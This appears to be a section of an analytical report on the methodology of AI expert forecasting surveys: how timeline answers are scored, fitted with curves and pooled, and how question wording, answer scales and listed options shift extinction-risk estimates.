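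By Levermore's count, 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The researchers' median answers implied about 9. Their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't), was 0.19. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. When Levermore multiplied or divided every predicted time by 1.5, the score worsened to about 0.26.

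All of these answers came from the fixed-probabilities format. Levermore left out the fixed-years answers because the first date in that format, 10 years, was still some way off. The fixed-probabilities format did reasonably well, but there is no fixed-years score to compare it with. The test in which every task took longer doesn't show that the fixed-years format is better, even though that format usually gives later dates. When Levermore compared the formats on ten of the tasks, the fixed-years answers were later for five, the same for three and earlier for two.

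Round numbers make that test even less reliable. Levermore didn't fit curves to the answers, so a task with a 10% chance at 3 years and a 50% chance at 10 years counted as a 10% chance at 5.5 years. A task with a 50% chance at 5 years, a very natural answer, counts as 50% because 5 years is just inside the 5.5-year cut-off. Delaying that date by a fifth, to 6 years, makes the task count as 10%. This may be why delaying the dates by a fifth raised the score from 0.19 to 0.25, while bringing them forward by the same factor raised it only to 0.21.

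The 10-year answers from 2016 reached their target date in 2026, so someone could now score both formats on the same tasks. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, but two of the tasks show what it would involve.

In 2016, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 25% chance that within 10 years AI could write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade and pass a plagiarism detector. The median fixed-probabilities respondent gave a 50% chance within 7 years, which implies at least 50% within 10 years. AI can now write such essays, so the fixed-years answer has a Brier score of 0.56 and the fixed-probabilities answer has one of at most 0.25, where lower is better.

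For telephone banking, the fixed-years answer was 40%, and the fixed-probabilities answer again implies at least 50%. The survey requires the AI to serve customers as well as human operators do, including on unusual requests, "without annoying customers more than humans". Which format did better depends on whether we judge that AI has met this standard. If it has, the fixed-years answer scores 0.36 and the fixed-probabilities answer scores 0.25 or better. If it hasn't, the scores are 0.16 and 0.25 or worse.

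### Milestones from 2023

The 2023 survey added harder tasks, and AI has achieved some of them earlier than forecast. Coding agents can already build a payment-processing website from a set of specifications, and can download and fine-tune an open language model from a one-sentence description. The combined forecasts gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to do each by 2028.

The mathematical milestones are harder to score. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance that within 27 years, or by around 2050, AI could solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The system must be given a list of unsolved problems and solve one "without more input from humans", so a proof wouldn't count if people contributed important steps. People could also dispute the date, because under the survey's definition a task counts as feasible up to a year before a leading lab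 could finish it.

The survey's forecast for another mathematical milestone was 22 years. To reach it, AI must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for today's top journals. It must also come up with the theorems itself, so solving a famous problem someone else posed wouldn't be enough.

The published forecasts for all these tasks combine the two formats, so they don't show which group did better. Someone could separate them using the anonymised data, which has roughly 125 answers per format for each task. If the usual gap between formats holds for these tasks, the fixed-years group gave later dates and missed by more on the tasks that AI achieved early.

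### What early arrivals can show

When events arrive early, the format with earlier dates will usually score better, whether or not it is well calibrated. Suppose one group gives every one of ten milestones a 50% chance by 2026, and another gives every one a 25% chance. Their Brier scores depend on how many of the milestones happen:

| Forecast for every milestone | Eight of ten happen | Two of ten happen |
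|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.46 | 0.16 |

If eight milestones happen, the first group's forecasts are more accurate than the other group's, but they aren't well calibrated, since 80% of the events it called 50% likely will have happened. The first group also knows nothing about which milestones would come first. It does better because it was less pessimistic about AI progress in a period when progress was fast, and it would have done worse than the other group in a slower decade.

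Ten milestones also provide less evidence than they seem to. Language models let AI write essays, produce simple code and answer factual questions, so a forecaster who failed to foresee language models would have predicted all three too late. These errors should count as closer to one mistake than three.

Looking only at milestones AI has reached also creates a selection problem, because it leaves out evidence against early dates, such as tasks that researchers expected by 2021 but that still haven't happened. Levermore avoided this problem by scoring all 32 tasks, 22 of which had not happened. Grace and colleagues found another sign that early dates can be wrong. Researchers in the later surveys gave later dates than those in the 2016 survey for 15 of the 18 tasks compared.

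Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast was that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

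If experts generally predict dates that are too late, a format that produces earlier dates will tend to be more accurate. This is the best argument for giving the fixed-probabilities format more weight, but it is an argument about experts' bias, so it applies equally to any other way of making their dates earlier, such as subtracting ten years from every answer. Todd's evidence also covers only a year and a half, while the disagreement over HLMI is about whether it is 17 or 34 years away. Experts whose forecasts for next year's benchmarks are too late could still expect machines to learn the last few tasks too early.

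Forecasts can also be too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress over the following years. Two of the scenario's authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data in July 2026, they raised the figure to about 75%. Somewhat later dates would have been more accurate on those measures.

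## From individual answers to one headline year

The two timing formats produce different kinds of answers that can't be averaged directly, so Grace and colleagues first turn each person's three points into a complete curve.

### From three answers to a curve

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, answer the HLMI question. Ana gets the fixed-probabilities format and answers 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Ben gets the fixed-years format and answers 0% within 10 years, 10% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years.

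Grace and colleagues fit a *gamma distribution* to each person's answers. Its cumulative curve starts at zero and rises towards 100%:

> *F*(*t*) = (1 ÷ Γ(*k*)) × the integral of *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) from 0 to *t*/*θ*

Here *t* is the number of years ahead, *k* controls the shape of the curve, and *θ* stretches it over a longer or shorter time. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. The fitting program looks for the *k* and *θ* that make the squared errors as small as possible:

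> (*F*(*t*₁) − *p*₁)² + (*F*(*t*₂) − *p*₂)² + (*F*(*t*₃) − *p*₃)²

For Ana, the best values are a *k* of about 1.6 and a *θ* of about 15.5 years, and the curve passes within a percentage point of all three answers. For Ben, the best values are a *k* of about 4.6 and a *θ* of about 9.4 years. Ben's curve is at 1% at 10 years, where Ben said 0%, because a gamma curve is above zero at any time after year 0.

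The next step is to average everyone's probabilities at each year:

> Average(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) ÷ *n*

| Years ahead | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 1% | 12% |
| 20 | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 30 | 70% | 28% | 49% |
| 40 | 82% | 50% | 66% |

The average reaches 50% between 30 and 31 years, so a survey of these two people in 2023 would report a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2053. Ana thinks HLMI will probably have arrived well before then, and Ben thinks it probably won't have.

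The method treats every typed number as exact. Most rounding errors cancel out across hundreds of people, but they can matter more when the method extrapolates the curve far beyond the answers, as it does for FAOL. The median answers in the fixed-years format were 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve fitted to exactly those answers reaches 50% in about 150 years. Changing the 2% to 1% makes the forecast more sceptical about the next 20 years, but the curve then reaches 50% in about 120 years, 30 years earlier, because it climbs more steeply from 1% to 10% than from 2% to 10% and keeps climbing.

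### When the curve misses an answer

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two of a person's answers exactly, but usually not all three. Adamczewski compared the fitted curves with the original answers and found that the typical fit was acceptable but more than 15% were extremely poor. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

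Least squares allows this because it counts the error as only 10 percentage points. It also treats a 5-point error at 99% the same as a 5-point error at 50%, although the first is a much bigger change in odds. In the worst cases, the curve matched two answers and ignored the third, which was always the 10% or 90% answer and never the 50% one. Adamczewski prefers the *log loss*, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily:

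> −Σ [*p* log *F*(*t*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *F*(*t*))]

Switching to the log loss removed the extreme misfits but hardly changed the combined curve. Adamczewski then tried other standard distributions and "flexible" curves designed to pass through all three points, but none of them changed the combined result much. Adamczewski posted the code in *espai*, under the username tadamcz, so anyone can switch between five families of curve, three measures of error and five ways of pooling.

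Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why the poor fits matter so little. Part of the reason must be that averaging, like least squares, depends on differences in probability rather than in odds. When one person's 90% becomes 99.98%, the odds change greatly, but the average of 1,000 people rises by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The published date also depends on where the average crosses 50%, and the fits were never at their worst there.

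These tests don't cover the assumption, shared by all the curves, that HLMI and FAOL are certain to happen eventually. The curves are cumulative distributions of arrival dates, which always approach 100%. A researcher who thinks there is only a 10% chance that FAOL will *ever* happen could honestly answer 0%, 2% and 10%, and the analysis would still give that person a 50% date about 150 years away.

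### Respondents who wrote "never"

Respondents given the fixed-probabilities format can write "never" instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues coded "never" as 100,000,000 years in 2023, but in 2022 they used the longest time any other respondent had given.

They report that the results don't depend on the exact number. Suppose someone gives 50 years for a 10% chance, 200 years for a 50% chance and "never" for a 90% chance. A gamma curve that fits the first two answers is practically at 100% by 10 million years, and so also by 100 million. It misses the last answer by 10 points whichever number is used, so this person's view that FAOL may never happen has no effect on the result.

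Very few people wrote "never". Three such answers among about 390 people would produce an average close to the 784,000 years found for a 50% chance of FAOL. For the 90% point of HLMI, the average was 457,000 years, so four of the 875 respondents probably wrote "never". Averaging years would let these few people determine the result, whereas averaging probabilities gives a person whose curve stays at zero no more weight than anyone else.

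### Zeros and hundreds in other pooling formulas

Averaging probabilities has its own weakness, because it barely distinguishes between small ones. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters who say 1% and 10%, for an average of 5.5%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead, the average is 5.05%, although that forecaster now thinks the event is ten times less likely.

Some forecasting researchers therefore recommend the *geometric mean of odds*. It converts each probability *p* to odds, multiplies everyone's odds together and takes the *n*th root:

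> pooled odds = [ *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) × … × *p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ) ]^(1/*n*)

In the same example, the pooled probability falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But an answer of 0% has odds of zero, so one such answer makes the whole product zero. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the result 100%. If one person answers 0% and another 100%, the formula multiplies zero by infinity and the result is undefined.

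Answers of 0% and 100% are both common in the AI Impacts data. Many fitted curves also get too close to 0% or 100% for a computer to distinguish from those values. Computers store tiny numbers more precisely than numbers just below 1, so they can round a very high probability to exactly 100% without rounding an equally extreme low one to 0%. Adamczewski points out that this gives the optimists an unfair advantage.

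*Winsorizing* avoids the problem by replacing the most extreme answers with less extreme ones, but the result then depends on the chosen limit. Suppose half of a group says 0% and the other half says 50%. If we replace the zeros with 1%, the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. Replacing them with 0.1% gives about 3%, and replacing them with 10% gives 25%, the same as the ordinary average. Adamczewski similarly found that the ordinary average of the real data was roughly equivalent to treating everything below 10% as 10% and everything above 90% as 90%. That discards a lot of information, particularly when the survey itself asks for dates at 10% and 90%.

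### Mean or median

The other practical option is to take the median probability at each year. Suppose five researchers give these probabilities for an event:

| | Five answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| By an early date | 0%, 0%, 2%, 10%, 70% | 16% | 2% |
| By a late date | 10%, 80%, 95%, 100%, 100% | 77% | 95% |

The one optimist raises the mean for the early date, and the one sceptic lowers it for the late date. Neither affects the median, so it is lower than the mean for the early date and higher for the late date, which makes the group look much more confident. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations.

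Adamczewski chose the median partly because it gives the same result whether we pool probabilities or years, but wasn't sure that this could be proved. It can be proved for an odd number of steadily rising curves. The median probability for a given year is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the respondents have reached 50% by then, and the median of their 50% dates falls in or before that year under the same condition. With an even number, the two results can differ slightly. For example, the median of Ana's and Ben's 50% dates is exactly 30 years, but their pooled curve reaches 50% a little later. The difference hardly matters with hundreds of respondents.

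The table shows the published estimates and Adamczewski's preferred one, which uses medians and flexible curves and also combines the answers about HLMI and FAOL. (Adamczewski's own calculation of the FAOL average reaches 50% in 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

| Estimate | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
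| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Using medians instead of means has little effect on the headline years. According to Adamczewski, keeping HLMI and FAOL separate and using medians gives 50% dates very similar to 2047 and 2116. The time between the 20% and 80% dates changes a great deal. It is 792 years for the published FAOL curve and 79 years for HLMI, but 55 years for the combined median, even though the combined estimate includes everyone who disagreed about either question.

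Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and suggests showing the range of opinion alongside it. The middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Without those ranges, "20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103" sounds as if respondents mostly agreed.

Disagreement also makes the published FAOL date unstable. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The average of the two clusters rises slowly because it increases only as respondents move from the low cluster to the high one. The FAOL average takes 65 years to rise from 20% to 50% and another 727 to reach 80%, so a small change in the answers can move the 50% date by many years. The HLMI average is much steeper around 50%, which makes its date more stable.

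### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

The largest difference in the timing data comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

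The text of the 2023 paper gives 2136 for the 2016 FAOL forecast, while its appendix gives 2138. The original forecast was 122 years, which the 2016 paper's abstract rounds to 120. The more exact date is therefore 2138, and 2136 probably comes from the rounded figure. The FAOL question drew 97 answers in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in the raw medians, so curve fitting didn't create it. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports a median time until a 50% chance of 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for FAOL. In the fixed-years format, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousandfold difference.

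The order of the two dates is even stranger than the gap between them. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up every occupation, so HLMI shouldn't come before FAOL. The same problem appears with single jobs. In 2023, the combined forecasts put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI, although surgery and AI research are presumably among the tasks HLMI has to cover.

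Several differences between the questions could be responsible.

Respondents may think of a task as something narrow and well specified, like translating a document, and an occupation as including vaguer responsibilities, like deciding what a company should do next. Machines could then do every "task" long before they could do every job. Some respondents may also have thought of tasks as mental work and occupations as including physical work. Under either reading, respondents were estimating dates for two different events, and the HLMI they had in mind was much easier to achieve than HLMI as defined.

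**Disruption.** The HLMI question's instruction to assume no major disruption to science can't explain much of the gap. The FAOL question didn't include it, so respondents could allow for wars or other catastrophes, which would make their dates later. But in the 2023 fixed-years format, the average chance within 10 years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. For the instruction alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to believe there was about a two-in-three chance of a disruption serious enough to prevent FAOL within the decade. Hardly anyone believes that, and many respondents probably didn't read the instruction closely enough for it to matter.

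The question about full automation of labor (FAOL) came after a series of questions about single occupations. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the question just before it asks for a date for the occupation that the respondent named as among the last to be automated. In 2016, the median answers were 50, 100 and 200 years for that occupation and 50, 90 and 200 years for FAOL. Both also fell in 2023, when the trimmed mean for a 50% chance dropped by 32 years for the last occupation and 38 years for FAOL.

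We would expect this if people anchored on the number they had just typed, but also if they answered carefully, because full automation can't come before the last occupation is automated. The earlier questions may have improved the FAOL answers by making people think about the hardest jobs. (In 2023, the most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, so many respondents seem to have thought that work like their own would be among the last to be automated.) The HLMI question didn't ask anyone to name the hardest task, so people may have pictured typical tasks when they tried to imagine "every task".

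The earlier questions and the meaning of "task" seem the most plausible of these explanations. Both imply that people answering about HLMI overlooked some of the hardest work, which could explain why HLMI was predicted to arrive before surgeons and AI researchers are automated. But we can't tell from this survey how much either contributed. AI Impacts gave some respondents the HLMI question with the instruction about disruption, and others the FAOL question with the questions about jobs. No group got FAOL without the job questions, or HLMI after them. Random assignment can therefore show that the two sets of questions produce different dates, but not which difference in wording or order is responsible.

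Nobody answered both questions, so we don't know whether one person would give two dates 70 years apart. A researcher who saw both definitions on the same page might well notice the conflict and change one answer.

### One date or two

Adamczewski argues that AI Impacts should combine HLMI and FAOL into one estimate, because the definitions are similar enough to treat as two versions of the same question and because people will remember only one date. If the survey publishes two, readers can choose the one that suits them.

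To see which date people report, Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, omitting the survey's FAOL date of 2116. One gave both, and none gave only FAOL. Seven articles are too few to estimate the proportion precisely, but the preference for HLMI is clear.

The combined estimate resamples the FAOL answers, which came from fewer respondents, so that the two questions have equal weight. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski would rather people quote the 20% and 80% dates than the single year 2073, and has only "moderate" confidence that combining the questions is an improvement.

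Adamczewski also points out that Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, which give very different dates, so anyone who objects to pooling different versions of a question should also object to 2047. This is a fair challenge, but the two cases aren't quite the same. The two formats use the same definition of HLMI and ask for points on the same curve, so at least one set of answers must be wrong about what researchers believe. Averaging them is a reasonable compromise when we don't know which is wrong. The HLMI and FAOL answers, however, could both be right. If people took "every task" to mean well-specified tasks and "every occupation" to mean whole jobs, they may expect the first around 2047 and the second around 2116. The pooled date of 2073 would then not be a forecast of either.

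The equal weighting is also hard to justify. It assumes the two questions measure the same belief equally well, but the FAOL date depends much more on extrapolation, and respondents seem to ignore some of the hardest tasks when they answer the HLMI question. If AI Impacts had asked a third version of the question, the combined date would have changed without any researcher changing their mind. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", but pools the answers anyway because people need a usable result.

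The combined estimate is still a useful correction for anyone who has heard only the 2047 date, because it shows how much the date depends on which question we count. It is harder to use as a forecast, because if HLMI arrived in 2047 and FAOL in 2073, we couldn't say whether the combined forecast had been right or 26 years too late.

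## How the answer scale, examples and listed options move risk estimates

Published timeline dates are produced by curve fitting and averaging, but a median risk estimate is usually a number that one respondent typed. Anything in a question that changes what people type can therefore directly change the published median. The largest recorded effect of this kind comes from a survey of the public that Karger and colleagues (2023) ran alongside the XPT.

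### Percentages and "1 in X"

When Karger and colleagues asked 912 college graduates for percentages, the median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, they showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes a US president. Participants then estimated each risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in X.

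| Median estimate by 2100 | Percentages, no examples | "1 in X", with examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The widely quoted factor of 750,000 is for extinction from all causes, and the drop for AI alone was slightly smaller. Both surveys drew on the same sample, so a difference between two groups of people is unlikely to explain the drop. Nobody could sensibly hold both beliefs, because a 1 in 20 chance makes extinction a serious possibility within the lifetime of today's children, while a 1 in 15 million chance is lower than a particular newborn's chance of becoming president.

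The relative size of the two risks changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Many respondents may have had a rough sense of how AI compared with other dangers but no number in mind for either.

The median superforecaster in the XPT gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. The graduates' percentages were five times higher than that, and their "1 in X" answers were 150,000 times lower. This is some evidence that the percentages were more accurate, even though the graduates gave the "1 in X" answers after seeing some real probabilities. But superforecasters also answered in percentages, and might have given lower numbers on the "1 in X" scale.

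### The scale or the examples

Karger and colleagues introduced the "1 in X" scale and the examples together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results, one reader argued that the scale would matter even with hardly any examples. The reader's explanation was that people mostly see odds used for very unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for events like elections, where the chances are usually between 5% and 95%. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore answer 1% on a percentage scale and 1 in a million on an odds scale.

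Another reader expected the examples to matter more. Someone who has just read that lightning kills 1 in 300,000 people, and who thinks extinction is less likely than that, has to give a smaller chance. The median answers of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are fairly close to the 1 in 10 million for the future president. We would expect this if people started from a comparably far-fetched event and adjusted from there.

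The second reader suggested an experiment with two new groups. One group would answer in percentages after seeing the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would answer as "1 in X" after seeing more common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five and a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident.

| Scale | No examples | Rare events | Common events |
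|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | Median of 5% | Proposed | |
| "1 in X" | | Median of 1 in 15 million | Proposed |

Tiny probabilities in the first new group would show that the examples are enough to cause the effect, and tiny probabilities in the second would show that the scale is enough. A high median in the second group would be harder to interpret, because examples between 1 in 2 and 1 in 100 could pull answers up and hide the effect of the scale. Adding a group that answered in the form "1 in X" with no examples would solve this.

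In 2023 an employee of the institute said in the same discussion that it had a project in progress on forecasting low probabilities. In November 2025 a LEAP report author said that LEAP included its own framing tests and that the results would follow. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the "1 in X" experiment with experts, and in October 2025 AI Impacts knew of only one observation of the effect.

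### Whether experts would react the same way

AI researchers answered in percentages, without a list of rare events for comparison, and their median was 5%. If they reacted as the graduates did, we could learn very little from that figure about how dangerous they think AI is.

The institute's employee, speaking personally, thought the XPT's participants were probably less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities and odds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the XPT results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) did find that the experts' views were hard to shift by argument. Four months of discussion moved neither the experts nor the superforecasters much, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

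However, a person can hold a firm view without having a precise probability in mind. A specialist might be certain that AI extinction is "unlikely but worth worrying about" but much less certain whether that means 1 in 30 or 1 in 3,000. The argument that respondents have considered views is also weaker for the AI Impacts survey, in which only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

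The reader who raised the issue replied that the effect could be far smaller in experts and still matter. The XPT medians for AI extinction by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for domain experts. If switching to odds lowered superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and experts' estimates ten-thousandfold, the medians would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and the well-known disagreement between the groups would disappear. Even a tenfold reduction would lower the AI researchers' 5% to 1 in 200.

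Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, though they expect subject knowledge and quantitative training to reduce it. They also point to evidence against it in the survey. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI risk had a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought "little" or "very little". If examples of unlikely events lowered estimates, the first group should have given lower ones, because they have presumably come across more such examples.

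This evidence is weaker than it looks. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to think about it, as Grace and colleagues note elsewhere. Researchers who follow the debate will also have seen many percentage estimates of AI risk, which could anchor them to higher numbers. Since so few people answer between 5% and 10%, a fairly small difference in opinion could separate the two medians.

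AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that if a researcher's real estimate is 0.0001% and they feel obliged to type a whole number, they should type 0 or 1, and it's "hard to see how you would get to 5%". This is a good argument against the idea that researchers round tiny probabilities up to 5%. But the graduates' median was also 5% before it became 1 in 15 million, and they probably hadn't rounded up from a tiny number. More likely, they had no definite number and chose one that seemed reasonable on the scale in front of them. Researchers who had barely considered the question could have done the same.

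The FAQ's point about higher answers is more convincing. Many researchers gave 10%, 20% or 50%, and it is hard to believe that someone who answers 50% means a minuscule chance. A drop anywhere near 750,000-fold therefore seems very unlikely among AI researchers. A tenfold drop is much more plausible, particularly for those who answered 1%, 2% or 5%.

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of an added example on researchers, though on a much milder question. Respondents read a list of examples of AI safety research and said how much society should prioritise it. Half of the 1,329 respondents in 2023 saw four examples, and the other half saw a fifth about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers were almost identical (*p* = 0.56). This shows that researchers don't react to every small change in a question, but these respondents chose from options ranging from "much less" to "much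 more" rather than giving a number.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

Each respondent in the 2023 AI Impacts survey also answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction. The general version asked how likely "future AI advances" are to cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general version.

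| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI cause, any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Any AI cause, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Neither change should raise a coherent estimate. AI can't be more likely to wipe out humanity within 100 years than to do so at any time, since the second possibility includes the first. The same reasoning applies to the version about control, because losing control of an AI system is one way AI advances could cause extinction.

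When the question set a 100-year limit, researchers' mean estimate was slightly lower than for the general question, as it should be. The share who gave at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, a difference that chance alone would produce only about one time in a hundred. A small drop makes sense because the combined forecast gives HLMI roughly an 80% chance of arriving by 2110, so most of the danger should fall within the 100 years.

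Respondents failed this test for the specific cause. Because answers cluster at round numbers, the medians of 5% and 10% exaggerate the difference, but the mean was also 3.2 points higher. If the answers have a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is plausible for data like these, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, although only 149 and 162 people answered the two questions.

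The extra detail may have made catastrophe easier to imagine. "Future AI advances" could bring to mind better medical scans as easily as a disaster, while "human inability to control" AI describes something going badly wrong. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans couldn't control AI, for which a higher answer would be reasonable.

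Either way, this causes a problem for how AI Impacts combines the three questions. It argues in its FAQ that if some researchers say the risk is at least 5% within 100 years, and others say it is at least 5% from a narrower cause, then the group must put the general risk at 5% or more. By the same logic, the 10% median for loss of control would put the general risk at 10% or more, but the researchers who answered the general question had a median of 5%. The conclusion that the median is at least 5% still holds, because it follows from the general question alone.

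### Five outcomes that must add up to 100%

The best-known risk figure, 5% for "extremely bad", comes from a question in which respondents must assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five outcomes.

The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that the probabilities people give depend on how a question divides up the possibilities, an effect they called *partition dependence*. They suggested that people start by giving every listed option an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

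Suppose you ask people for the chance that a stranger's car is red, the chance that it is blue, and the chance that it is some other colour. People who start by giving each option an equal share begin at 33% for red. If you list red, blue, white, black, silver and "other", they begin at about 17%, although the number of red cars on the road is the same.

We can write the pull towards equal shares as a weighted average:

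> answer = *w* × (100% ÷ *n*) + (1 − *w*) × belief

Here *n* is the number of options and *w* is the strength of the pull toward equal shares, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the person divides 100% equally). With five options, an equal share is 20%. Someone who believes an extremely bad outcome has a 1% chance, but adjusts four fifths of the way from equal shares (*w* = 0.2), will arrive at 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 4.8% and probably type 5%.

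Working backwards gives the belief behind an answer of 5% for different strengths of pull:

| Strength of the pull (*w*) | Belief behind an answer of 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.25% |
| 0.25 | 0% |

A fairly weak pull could account for most of a 5% answer. The pull's weight, *w*, can't be above 0.25 for anyone who answers 5%, because a higher value would imply that they believed the probability was negative. Respondents who answered 0% show no pull at all. Zhang and colleagues used the same five outcomes in 2019 and got a median of 2% for the worst one, so *w* was at most 0.1 for the median respondent. Listing five outcomes therefore doesn't force people to answer 5%.

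Partition dependence also predicts that people will give higher answers when a survey asks about extinction separately, because that question has only two possible outcomes and an equal share is therefore 50% instead of 20%. The AI Impacts data fit this prediction. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the means for the three separate extinction questions were between 14.4% and 19.4%. Almost every respondent answered both kinds of question, so this isn't a difference between groups.

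The gap is surprising because the 9% should, if anything, be the higher figure. "Extremely bad" covers extinction and presumably other disasters, and respondents were told to assume that HLMI will exist, which should make an AI catastrophe more likely.

The gap could have other causes. Some researchers might regard permanent disempowerment as only "on balance bad", so the separate questions would cover outcomes that "extremely bad" doesn't. Respondents also reached the extinction questions at the end of the survey, after they had spent time thinking about AI's effects. To measure partition dependence properly, AI Impacts would have to give random groups different lists, for example by splitting "extremely bad" into "human extinction" and "other extremely bad outcomes". If the two new options added up to much more than the old one, the list itself would be raising the estimate.

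### The complaint that the survey invites alarming answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He felt that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected in particular to questions that tell respondents to assume HLMI will be built. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

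The 5% estimate assumes that HLMI is built. A researcher who gives a 5% chance of disaster if HLMI is built, and an 80% chance that it ever will be, puts the overall chance of disaster from HLMI at 4%. News reports that leave out this assumption therefore slightly overstate the risk. But the assumption can't explain the high estimates, because the three extinction questions didn't include it and their medians were just as high or higher.

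Dietterich's refusal also shows how the questions could affect who answers. According to Grace and colleagues, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. If they had all stayed, more than nine in ten of them would have had to answer below 5% to bring the median for "extremely bad" below 5%. That seems unlikely, especially since AI Impacts says extinction first comes up on the third page, after many of them had probably left.

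Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without saying how extinction would happen. His complaint about vagueness is reasonable, but a more specific question might not have lowered the estimates. Of the three versions of the question, the one that came closest to naming a mechanism, human inability to control AI, got the highest estimates.

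The article also reports concerns about AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity's survival. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she has written about the arguments against AI causing extinction and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. The funding is a good reason to examine the survey's wording closely, but it isn't evidence that any particular question raised the estimates.

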